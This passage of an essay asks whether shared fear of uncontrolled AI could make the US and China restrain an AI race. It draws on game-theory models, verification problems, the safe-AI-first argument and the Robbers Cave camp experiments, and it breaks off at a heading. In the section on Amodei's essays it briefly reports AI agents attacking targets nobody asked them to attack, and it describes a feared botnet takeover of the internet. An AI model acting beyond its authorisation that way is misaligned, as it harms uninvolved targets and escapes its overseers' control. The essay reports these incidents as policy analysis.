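*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that much of this literature builds on. Several teams each choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

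Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and capability matters as much as risk-taking (μ = 1). The equilibrium safety level is then μ/(en), where e is the level of enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. With two teams at full enmity (e = 1), the safety level is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 1 and the risk vanishes. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

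In that model somebody always builds the AI, so a team that hates its rival can never feel safe by stopping. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* instead assumes that if both sides stop, nothing happens and nobody is defeated. If W is the value of winning, D is the harm from catastrophe, and q is the chance that the winner loses control, then racing against a restrained rival has an expected value of (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D). Mutual restraint is therefore stable at any risk above 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, or above 50 percent if the two are equal.

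The payoff for losing does not appear in that formula, and the post correctly concludes that fear of defeat cannot turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. But fear of defeat does raise the amount of trust required. Suppose the payoff is 1 for winning and −9 for catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. If the payoff for defeat is −1, restraint is the better choice when the rival is at least 44 percent likely to restrain itself. If the payoff for defeat is −9, as the slogan implies, that threshold rises to 80 percent. Two governments could both prefer a world without superintelligence and still race, because each fears what would happen if it held back and the other did not.

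### A danger that starts at an unknown point

All these models treat racing as one clear act with a known risk. Real governments would have to judge how much racing is too dangerous, and an experiment on climate cooperation suggests that uncertainty about this limit could make restraint much harder. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) had groups of people contribute money to avoid a shared loss. When players knew how much the group had to contribute, fear of the loss sustained cooperation, and uncertainty about the size of the loss did little harm. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much they needed to contribute to avoid the loss.

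An invented example shows how uncertainty about a threshold can bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Ten players each lose 20 euros unless the group pays in 100. If nine have paid 10 euros each, the tenth can avoid losing 20 euros by paying 10, so he pays. But if the required sum is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 euros, each extra euro paid within that range reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth 2 euros to the group but only 20 cents to the person who pays, so each player is better off keeping the euro.

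AI looks more like the uncertain version, because nobody knows which model would be the first that humans could not control. But the result may not fully apply to AI, for two reasons. With two states instead of ten players, each bears half of the total loss, so each has less to gain from leaving the sacrifice to the other. Governments could also agree to treat an observable limit, such as the computing power used in training, as the threshold. This would give them a clear line to coordinate on, though the danger might begin at a different point.

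### Checking without giving too much away

Imperfect inspection can work in an assurance game if it makes each side confident enough that the other will show restraint. Katzke and Futerman argue that the confidence needed is low when a race is much worse than mutual restraint. With their numbers, it is 1/9, or about 11 percent. Inspectors would have a much harder job if it were 80 percent, as in the example above.

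Inspection can also make a state less secure. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it exposes the state to attack. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns which weapons it does hold. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the tradeoff is worst when military and civilian uses look alike and when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces.

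Katzke and Futerman concede that general-purpose AI fits that description badly, which makes a treaty harder. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because no economy depends on it yet and a project to build it would need enormous data centers that satellites can see. They add that such a project could become harder to spot if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far less computing power. Their argument also assumes that the project would look different from ordinary commercial work. If a company reached superintelligence by building ever larger versions of its existing products in the same buildings, inspectors would have little way to tell the two apart.

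Armstrong and colleagues also found that, in their two-team example at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when both teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that sees a close competitor cuts corners to stay ahead. The teams in the model cannot agree to stop, so the finding does not count against verifying a treaty. But it suggests that inspectors should report whether a state is complying, not how advanced its AI is.

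### Restraint from fear of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) proposed a different basis for restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that a state that tried to dominate through AI would face sabotage from its rivals, beginning with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

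The threat of sabotage can make restraint the better choice even in the first table, where neither state worries about losing control. Suppose a state that races against a restrained rival gets 10.5 points if its project survives and 9 if the project is wrecked. Restraint, which gives it 10, is then better once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds one third. Each government has to fear what the other would do with AI and know that the other shares this fear, but neither has to believe that AI is dangerous in itself.

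The threat of sabotage makes restraint possible in cases where shared fear fails. A laggard that would otherwise race past a paused leader might hold back if the leader could wreck its project. But Katzke and Futerman also list this threat as a danger. A state may believe it can keep an attack on data centers limited, but its target may respond as if a war had begun. The attacker could also strike too late or miss a hidden site.

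If states held back because they feared sabotage, that would not confirm the common-enemy hypothesis, because each would be afraid of its rival rather than the AI. A state deterred by sabotage has reason to resume work as soon as it can hide or protect a project, whereas a state that fears the AI itself would still have reason to stop, at least while it believed its rival had stopped too.

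## Why believing alignment is solvable can favor racing

A government can fear uncontrolled AI and still hurry to build superintelligence, because it thinks the danger depends on who builds it. This safe-AI-first argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody will probably build superintelligence, whatever any one country decides.
2. Aligning it with its developers' goals is difficult but possible with enough time and care.
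3. Our side would take more care than the rival.
4. The danger is therefore a reason for our side to be first.

Optimism about alignment can make restraint less likely, even among people who take the danger seriously. Someone who thinks a superintelligence can't be aligned has no reason to want their own country to build one, because everyone would lose no matter who built it first. But if they think careful engineers could align it, they have a reason to want those engineers to be ahead.

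### The 10 and 20 percent example

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. If the United States considers all of these outcomes equally bad, it will build, because a 10 percent chance of disaster is better than a 20 percent chance.

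An agreement could change this decision by reducing the chance that China builds. If inspections convinced Washington that the chance was below 10 percent, say 5 percent, abstaining would be safer than building. But a government that grows more confident in its own engineers will want stricter proof that its rival has stopped. If progress on alignment cut American researchers' own risk of losing control to 2 percent, a 5 percent chance of Chinese cheating would again be a reason to build.

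The result also depends on treating domination by China as at least as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman do not work out the case where it is less bad, but a small extension of their example covers it. Let s be the chance that China would lose control of a superintelligence it built. Let d be the harm from Chinese domination, on a scale where loss of control counts as 1. Abstaining has an expected harm of 0.2 × [s + (1 − s)d], against 0.1 for building. The United States does better to abstain when s + (1 − s)d is below 0.5.

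| Chance that China would lose control | Abstaining is better if domination is less than |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 44 percent as bad as loss of control |
| 30 percent | 29 percent as bad |
| 50 percent or more | never better |

If Washington thinks China would be as careful as itself, it should abstain from building unless it thinks Chinese domination would be nearly half as bad as extinction. An American president who agreed with Arthur Compton that slavery was better than risking the end of mankind would abstain. But if Washington thinks China has more than an even chance of losing control, it should build even if Chinese rule would do no harm. In that case, distrust of China's engineers is enough to justify racing, and the only motive is fear of AI.

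The example also assumes that if the United States decides to build, it will finish first and avoid a catastrophic war. Suppose instead that there is a chance, p, that China finishes first or the race leads to such a war. If Washington counts either as the worst outcome, building carries a total risk of p + 0.1(1 − p), which exceeds the 20 percent risk of abstaining once p is above about 11 percent. The case for racing therefore requires high confidence that the United States would finish first without a catastrophic war.

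### A lead to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the best-known version of the argument in June 2024. The chapter summaries in Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness* describe controlling AI much smarter than humans as an unsolved but "solvable problem," and warn that failure could easily be catastrophic during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly build better ones. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to slow down at that point. Rendall and colleagues quote him saying that a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" part of its advantage to get safety right. He thought a lead of a year or two would leave a reasonable margin for this, but a month or two would not. Washington would then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime.

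Aschenbrenner's plan includes restraint, but only late in the race and on terms set by the leading state. China would accept limits because it had fallen behind, whether or not it feared the technology.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei made a related case that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority," which he hoped might lead to an "eternal 1991," after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman observe that such language gives Beijing and Moscow a clear reason to worry about their security. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk, which complicates the hope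 of making AI safe by putting it in the right hands.

By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this was because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

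His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible." None of these steps requires halting the training of new models.

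The essay takes a much harder line on China than its title suggests. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. He wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad, too. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible." Beijing's hostile reply is not surprising, because under this plan American companies would slow down together while their government worked to slow China down more. This is closer to Aschenbrenner's plan for spending a lead than to two rivals restraining themselves out of shared fear.

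Amodei restated his position on November 30 in a second essay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as saying that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Amodei added that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His case for continuing therefore depends explicitly on his belief that alignment is solvable.

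Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If he is right, the safe-AI-first argument would fail even if alignment is solvable, because the leader would run out of time before its researchers had finished. Lifland too would rather race than let China win, but he would first pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if that failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

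In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the other half of Amodei's case. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would keep control of an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant.

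### Whether the leader would slow down

A lead improves safety only if the leading state gives up some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat a safety regime as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Even a more cautious president would have reason to hesitate, because every month spent on safety brings the rival a month closer. The fear of the rival that justified building the lead is equally a reason to keep it.

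The United States may not have much of a lead to use. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the average Chinese model has trailed the American frontier by about seven months. The article suggests adding about two months because American companies often hold back their best models. The total is still less than the year or two that Aschenbrenner wanted.

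The racers can answer that only a leader can choose to slow down. A country that is behind would fall further back, and two countries that are level would each be afraid to slow down first. But according to ChinaTalk, a delay by American companies may shrink their lead by less than the length of the delay, because Chinese laboratories make some of their progress by following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy techniques that have already worked. Suppose these methods are worth six months of progress to China. If American companies then held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

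Delaying releases gives testers more time, but it does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, where a loss of control could begin. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in AI research would slow that growth. ChinaTalk expects such limits to erase a chunk of the American lead, though probably not all of it, so the leader could probably slow down somewhat and stay ahead. Whether it would is a political question, but the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could at least tell outsiders if a company had broken its promise.

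### When both sides think they are the careful one

A Chinese official could use the 10 and 20 percent example with the countries reversed, pointing out that the agents in the incident that frightened Amodei belonged to an American company and that Amodei reports similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. An American official could reply that, according to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out while American ones often hold theirs for months. Each official has enough evidence to convince himself but probably not the other.

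Suppose each government puts its own risk of losing control at 10 percent and its rival's at 60 percent. By the reasoning in the extended example, each should build, even if it doesn't fear being dominated. But they can't both be right about who is more careful. If each is right about its rival and wrong about itself, the risk is 60 percent whichever side wins, and that is the risk both governments entered the race to avoid. Each might have accepted a treaty if it had put its own risk at 60 percent too.

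The problem gets worse with more competitors. Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse," in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. If several groups honestly but imperfectly estimate the same danger, the group that underestimates it most will be most willing to go ahead. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and the people running several of them dismissed safety concerns.

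Supporters of racing can cite that survey. Some developers are more careful than others, and if a careful government holds back because it might be overestimating its own caution, it leaves AI development to people who have no such doubts. This is a fair argument against unilateral restraint, but a weaker one against a treaty that binds both sides, since neither would have to trust its own judgment of who is more careful.

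Sharing safety research is another alternative to racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that every state has an incentive to spread solutions to alignment, because none would benefit if its rival lost control. If American researchers learned how to align a superintelligence and published the method, China would have every reason to use it. Being more careful than a rival would then be a reason to do the research first, but not to build the superintelligence first. The best reply from those who favor racing is that a published method would not stop a rival from using superintelligence to dominate others, and that a rival with a safe way to build it would have one less reason to hesitate. Sharing therefore works best between governments that fear the AI more than they fear each other.

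### How racing can shrink the lead

Chinese laboratories can learn from each advance that American ones make. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow the American companies. Part of this figure comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which estimates that the leading American laboratories have about sixteen times the computing power of the Chinese ones. That should put them about thirteen months ahead, but distillation cuts that lead in half, by the institute's estimate.

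A rival could close more of the gap through theft. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, and that a spy who copied a finished model would save his country most of the cost of developing it. But strict security may put off talented researchers, and gathering the whole project in one guarded place makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

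Racing may also create a competitor. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. But they warn that it may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. In the extended example, an American project that provoked China into racing would backfire if it gave China more than about an 11 percent chance of finishing first.

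People who favor racing usually reply that China will build advanced AI anyway. If the chance that China builds it after an American withdrawal is 80 percent rather than 20 percent, building remains the better choice for the United States until China's chance of winning the race reaches about 78 percent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about Beijing's intentions.

They also think the United States can protect its lead. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies already have an advantage and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The company says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data harvested through distillation by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. But NDTV reports that China has kept narrowing the gap despite export controls, and that Washington has to be cautious because Beijing can restrict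 the rare earths used in American missiles and drones.

### Whether the rival would strike first

A large lead is best for AI safety, but it may also carry the greatest risk of war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. The United States might deceive China by keeping the project secret, though they think this unlikely because the project would need so much power and equipment. Or China might hold back because it thought it could still win, but that requires a race so close that the safety margin disappears. They also cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly ended up fighting the leader directly. War games are better evidence of how players reason than of what governments would do, but a country that expects to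 become defenseless does have a motive to act before that happens.

Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they supply much of the racers' best reply. Leaders who think of superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over work that looks harmless. An attack might also fail to destroy the program. But they add that a government might take the risk, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner planned to slow down at that same point and use the lead to work on safety.

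A supporter of racing could also use James Fearon's argument that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, China would have less reason to strike, since an American superintelligence could not disarm it. But a Chinese superintelligence could not disarm the United States either, so Washington would have less reason to hurry.

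## Field experiments that gave hostile groups a shared goal

In game models, each government's hopes and fears are fixed. Social psychologists have tested whether rivals come to see each other differently once they have to work together, and the best-known test is still Muzafer Sherif's summer camp of 1954. In under two weeks, two groups of boys went from burning each other's flags to asking for a shared bus home. Sherif deliberately left out a common enemy, although people sometimes cite the camp as proof that one unites rivals. The shared goals he used instead are less like an AI moratorium than they might seem.

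### The contest at Robbers Cave

*Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) describes a careful search for ordinary boys. All were about eleven, came from stable middle-class Protestant families in the same city, were doing well at school and had never met. The researchers also matched the two groups for traits such as height, athletic ability and popularity, according to Scientific American's *Revisiting Robbers Cave*. If the groups came to hate each other, religion, poverty, old grudges or unhappy childhoods could not explain it. The boys thought they were at a normal summer camp, but the counselors who lived with them were observers who took notes out of sight.

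In the first stage, the two groups stayed in separate parts of Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. Each soon had a leader, a flag and a name. Two homesick Eagles went home, leaving nine Eagles and eleven Rattlers.

The second stage was a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war, tent-pitching and other events. Each member of the winning group would get a medal and a four-bladed knife, and the losers would get nothing. Insults began before the first game. That evening the Eagles lost a tug-of-war, found the Rattlers' flag on the ballfield and burned it. The staff had planned to provoke the groups, but now they had little to do except make sure the Rattlers reached the field first the next morning and found the remains. The Rattlers then burned the Eagles' flag and raided their cabin at night. The Eagles raided back and filled socks with rocks in case of another attack.

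The staff broke up fights and adjusted the points for cabin inspections and skits to keep the score close. They then rigged the final treasure hunt so that the Eagles, the smaller group, would win, because they feared that the group would fall apart if it lost. By the end, neither group wanted to eat in the same hall as the other.

### Seven meetings and three shared problems

Sherif and colleagues began the last stage with simple contact, because many people believed that hostile groups would get along better if they met as equals. Over two days the boys came together seven times, for meals, films, a bean-counting experiment and Fourth of July firecrackers. They sat apart, traded insults and threw mashed potatoes. Contact alone failed here, but the trial lasted only two days and came right after a series of raids, so it shows little about what years of contact would do.

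The staff then cut off the water by closing the valve at the camp's tank and covering it with boulders. They also stuffed sacking into the tank's faucet. They told the boys that vandals had tampered with the system in the past, so that nobody would blame the camp. The Eagles and Rattlers searched different stretches of the pipe and met at the tank, where they took turns digging at the sacking for most of an hour until a counselor removed it with a wrench. The Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had come without canteens, but the two groups threw food at each other again at supper that evening.

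The next problem was paying for a film. The staff offered to get *Treasure Island* but said it cost $15, more than the camp could pay. One Rattler suggested that the Eagles pay everything. An Eagle then proposed that each group give $3.50, and both groups agreed. The Eagles had fewer boys, so each of them owed 39 cents while each Rattler owed 31, but the boys thought this was fair because the groups were paying the same amount. Governments negotiating limits might also find it easier to agree on the same limit for every country than on limits that burden every country equally.

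Two days later the staff took both groups to a lake sixty miles away, where the driver who was to fetch lunch pretended his truck wouldn't start. A Rattler suggested a tug-of-war against the truck. On the first pull, the Eagles mostly held one line of the rope and the Rattlers the other, but on the second the boys mixed on both lines. They cheered when the engine started, and by supper they were cooking and sitting together.

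The boys' answers to questions about each other changed too:

| Share of answers | Rattlers, after the contest | Rattlers, after the shared goals | Eagles, after the contest | Eagles, after the shared goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends chosen from the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Most disliked boys chosen from the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
| Unfavorable ratings of the other group | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |

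These changes are large, but they come from twenty boys in a single pair of groups. The experiment had no comparison camp where boys were left to calm down for a week. The interviewers were also the boys' own counselors, who knew what the experiment was supposed to find. It is harder to dismiss how the Rattlers spent a five-dollar prize on the journey home. They bought malted milks for everybody, though they knew the money would have covered all their own treats.

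### Why Sherif rejected a common enemy

Sherif had already tried a common enemy. In 1949 he ran a camp in Connecticut with two groups called the Red Devils and the Bulldogs, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave*. The hostility he created outlasted the experiment, so the staff put boys from both groups on one softball team to play against outsiders. Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* (1958) calls the results effective but says that uniting some groups against others means "larger and more devastating conflicts in the long run." He therefore left this method out in 1954.

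He objected that a common enemy only turns two rival camps into one large camp with a new rival. This objection is weaker for an alliance against misaligned AI, since no third group of people has to lose for the alliance to win. It regains much of its strength if "uncontrolled AI" comes to mean a particular country's AI, or if two great powers unite by policing everyone else.

The boys at Robbers Cave did face an unplanned common threat. After lunch at the lake, the Rattlers saw a water moccasin, a venomous snake, and got out of the water. When the Eagles arrived, all the boys stood on the pier for about fifteen minutes discussing the snake, and then swam together somewhere else. But they had already pulled the truck and shared a meal that day, so the snake probably did little to bring them together. Avoiding it also required little sacrifice, since the boys only had to walk a short distance.

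### The camp where the boys would not fight

Sherif ran an unsuccessful camp in 1953, between the two that worked. He took two groups, the Panthers and the Pythons, to Middle Grove in New York State. The boys blamed the camp administration for the friction, and the study had to stop. Sherif and colleagues give the episode only a couple of sentences in their book.

Gina Perry, an Australian psychologist and writer, got access to Sherif's archives, as the New Statesman reports, and looked for the boys, by then old men. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) describes two former Rattlers meeting in 2013 for the first time in 59 years. Her later book, *The Lost Boys*, describes how the staff at Middle Grove tried to start a feud by taking clothes from the boys' tents and cutting down the Panthers' flag, hoping that the Panthers would blame the Pythons. The Pythons swore on a Bible that they hadn't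 done it, and the Panthers believed them. When a staff member wrecked a tent and broke a boy's ukulele, the other boys helped put the tent back up and began to suspect the adults.

Perry concludes that Sherif had decided what he would find and kept adjusting the conditions until he found it. On her reading, Robbers Cave shows at least as much about the men running the camp as about the nature of boys. Publishers Weekly's review of her book, *The Lost Boys*, calls it unsatisfying but agrees that she uncovers some deep flaws in the experiment.

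Sherif's defenders focus more on the question he was asking. Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, recall his disagreement with the psychologist Gordon Allport about whether to study prejudice at the level of the individual or the group. Sherif wanted to show that relations between groups could turn normal boys hostile and then friendly again. Deliberately changing those relations was a legitimate way to do this, because experiments test a possible cause by changing it.

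The manipulation undermines any claim that hostility was bound to appear, but not the claim that conditions can produce or reduce it. A reader who knew only of Robbers Cave would badly overestimate how easily boys turn on each other, so the missing camp should have had its own chapter.

Earlier friendships may help explain why the camps turned out differently. At Middle Grove the boys had spent several days together before the staff divided them, whereas the Rattlers and Eagles first met as opponents. But the boys in the 1949 camp had also mixed at first, and their groups still became enemies, even though the staff had put many close friends in opposing groups.

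The boys of 1953 eventually had something like a common enemy in the staff. Their story is also a warning to anyone who wants to unite rivals by presenting them with a shared danger. The water shortage at Robbers Cave worked because the boys believed in it. If they had learned that Sherif's team had blocked the faucet, they might have kept cooperating, but probably against him. Jake Sullivan has described much the same suspicion in Beijing, which he says regards American proposals to limit AI as a trap. A sincere warning can meet that suspicion as easily as a false one.

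### What later experiments found

Lutfy Diab repeated Sherif's design in Lebanon with eighteen boys and published the results in 1970. He put Christians and Muslims in both groups, which called themselves the Blue Ghosts and the Red Genies. Serious fighting broke out between the two groups rather than between the two religions, and Diab had to end the camp before the stage of shared goals. His study therefore supports Sherif's claim that a new contest can matter more than an old division, but it didn't test whether shared goals can make peace.

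For *A Critical Test of the Sherifs' Robber's Cave Experiments* (1983), Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer watched a scout troop whose patrols competed at an annual camp. The boys had known each other for a long time, and contrary to the Sherifs' finding, the competition did not make the patrols hostile or noticeably more attached to their own side. Hostility seems to depend on a contest's social setting as well as the contest itself. The scouts belonged to one troop that would still exist after camp, which gave them a reason to limit their rivalry.

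At Robbers Cave, the joint efforts always succeeded. The truck was in working order, and the staff had a wrench ready for the faucet. In *The Effect of Types of Previous Interaction and Success of Combined Effort* (1977), Worchel, Andreoli and Folger tested what happens when a joint effort fails. Groups first competed, cooperated or worked separately, then worked together on tasks that the experimenters had arranged to go well or badly. Success made the groups like each other more, regardless of how they had interacted before. Former competitors who failed together liked each other less than they had before the joint task.

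In a follow-up experiment, *Determinants of the Effect of Intergroup Cooperation on Intergroup Attraction*, Worchel, Axsom and colleagues (1978) put some pairs of groups in matching uniforms and others in different ones. The paired groups first either competed or depended on each other, and then worked together. After the first phase, groups that had competed in different uniforms liked each other least. Working together then increased liking except when groups that had competed failed at the joint task, the same exception as in the earlier experiment. At the end, groups in different uniforms still liked each other less than groups dressed alike.

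The United States and China have long been competitors and still are, and the two sides are always visibly distinct. If the pattern holds for governments, a failed joint project could leave them worse off than no project. If Washington used the new incident channel to warn Beijing about a runaway model and Beijing reacted too late, each government could easily blame the other's incompetence or bad faith. This is a reason to begin with tasks that are likely to succeed, though unfortunately these tend to be the ones that require the least of both governments.

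In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Salma Mousa tested how far goodwill between teammates spreads. She randomly assigned Christians displaced by the Islamic State, many of whom distrusted their Muslim neighbors, to all-Christian football teams or to teams that included Muslims. Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize, to sign up for a mixed team the next season, and to be training with Muslims six months later. But they were not much more willing to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or to attend a mixed social event, and their general attitudes toward Muslims did not clearly improve.

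Mousa's study is much stronger evidence than Sherif's because she used random assignment, studied adults with a real and recent grievance, and measured their behavior long after the season ended. Her results also limit what we can expect from cooperation between specialists. American and Chinese researchers who test models together may well come to trust each other, and that would be valuable, but nothing in the Iraqi results suggests that this trust would spread to generals or legislators who took no part in the testing.

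### One group or two

Sherif explained the boys' attitudes by the relations between their groups. The boys became hostile when one group could win only if the other lost, and friendly when neither group could get what it wanted alone. Later psychologists added the theory of common ingroup identity, which holds that joint work reduces hostility because members of both groups begin to think of themselves as one larger group, and people treat members of their own group more generously. JoVE, which publishes videos about scientific experiments, offers this as a possible explanation of the results at Robbers Cave.

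Gaertner and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, start from evidence that merely sorting people into groups makes them favor their own side, which suggests that redrawing the boundary might reduce bias. In their experiment, they led members of two small groups to see everyone present as one group, as two groups or as separate individuals. Bias fell among people who saw one group because they came to like the former outsiders more. It also fell among those who saw only individuals, but because they came to like their former groupmates less.

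The theory fits the scene at the truck, where a Rattler included the Eagles when he said that "20 of us" could pull it. It also fits Worchel and colleagues' reasoning that different uniforms, past competition and failure all made it harder for people to let go of their old groups. Reagan similarly thought that an alien invasion would make Americans and Soviets think of themselves as human beings first.

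People often don't want to let go of their old groups. "We want to do some things by ourselves," one Eagle complained when the staff offered a film. At the end of camp, both groups still chose most of their friends from their own side. After riding back from the lake in a single truck, they lined up for supper in separate lines again, though they sat together inside.

Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown argued in the 1980s that cooperation works better when each group keeps its own identity and has its own part in the task. Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg later found support for this among Australian university students. Students from different faculties showed more bias against each other when the experimenters stressed only their shared university membership than when they stressed their faculties as well. Gaertner and his colleagues came to accept a version in which people identify with both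 their own group and the larger one, like two teams in the same league.

This objection is serious for anyone who hopes that fear of AI will make Americans and Chinese feel like one people, but it matters less for restraint. After a few days the Rattlers and Eagles agreed to take turns entering the mess hall first, a rule that makes sense only if both groups continue to exist. An arms agreement is the same kind of rule. Two governments can keep one while staying loyal to their own countries, provided each thinks the other will keep it too.

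### What changes when the groups are states

The staff cut off the water days after the Eagles had won the tournament and its prize knives, when the two groups still resented each other. The experiment therefore tested whether shared goals could repair relations after a contest, whereas Washington and Beijing would have to hold back while either could still win. A closer test would have asked the Rattlers and Eagles to call off the treasure hunt when their scores were nearly level.

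Adult staff also supervised the boys. They stopped fights, kept score, chose the problems, made sure each one had a solution, and could limit how badly the losers lost. The boys did not think of this as outside enforcement, but it kept a flag-burning from turning into a knife fight, and in Lebanon an adult had to end the camp. Two nuclear powers in a crisis have no one above them who could call it off.

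Pulling a truck is also very different from not building an AI. Everyone at the lake could see who was pulling on the rope. Neither group expected to start the truck alone, so neither was tempted to try, and within minutes the boys had the engine running. A state that refrains from building a superintelligence has no such visible result. Even if the agreement prevents a disaster, skeptics at home can say that nothing would have happened anyway. Each state also knows that the other could go ahead on its own, perhaps without being noticed.

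Joint work on AI safety is much more like the truck, as was the American and Soviet campaign against smallpox. Both sides contribute something and can see the result. Sherif's findings give fair reason to expect that such work, if it succeeds, would improve relations among the people who do it, but much weaker reason to expect either side to give up a capability it wants.

Robbers Cave produced one small case of mutual restraint, on the morning after the water shortage. The cook told both groups that if they kept throwing food, the cleaning up would leave her too little time to make such good meals. Sherif and colleagues note that the boys did not see her as having any special authority. When somebody was about to throw something at breakfast, an Eagle said, "Remember, you guys, no throwing," and the food fights ended. The boys had not yet become friends. When the Rattlers' leader heard about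 the trip to the lake later that morning, he asked whether "those damn Eagles" were going.

The groups stopped doing something harmful to both while they still disliked each other, which is how governments would behave if the common-enemy hypothesis is right. But the conditions were very favorable. The harm was certain and would come at the next meal, and anyone could see if a boy was still throwing food. Throwing food was fun but gave neither group an advantage, and a boy who stopped risked only being hit with food if the other side carried on. The cook could also carry out her own warning. An American or Chinese leader considering an AI moratorium would have none of these assurances.

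A leader also could not count on being followed. Sherif refused to rely on meetings between leaders because a leader who moves too far ahead of his group soon loses its support. At Robbers Cave, a leader eventually lost support by lagging behind. Mason, who had led the Eagles through the contest, kept asking for separate activities after most of the others had lost interest in them, and his group followed him less and less. Sherif and colleagues add that dissenters found it harder to make themselves heard once cooperation had begun to work. That took several successes in a row, and the boys had all pulled on the rope themselves. Most Americans and Chinese would only read about a joint success in AI safety, so a politician who opposed the next joint effort would probably keep more of his followers than Mason did.

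## Experiments on whether threat unites people or hardens hostility

Sherif left a common enemy out of the Robbers Cave experiment, but other psychologists have spent decades testing how fear affects people's attitudes toward outsiders. Participants have read or written about their own deaths, climate change, epidemics and robots that take human jobs. In some experiments they became more generous toward other groups, and in others more hostile. So a warning about AI could make Americans and Chinese trust each other less, even if it frightened both equally.

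### How fear could turn into hostility

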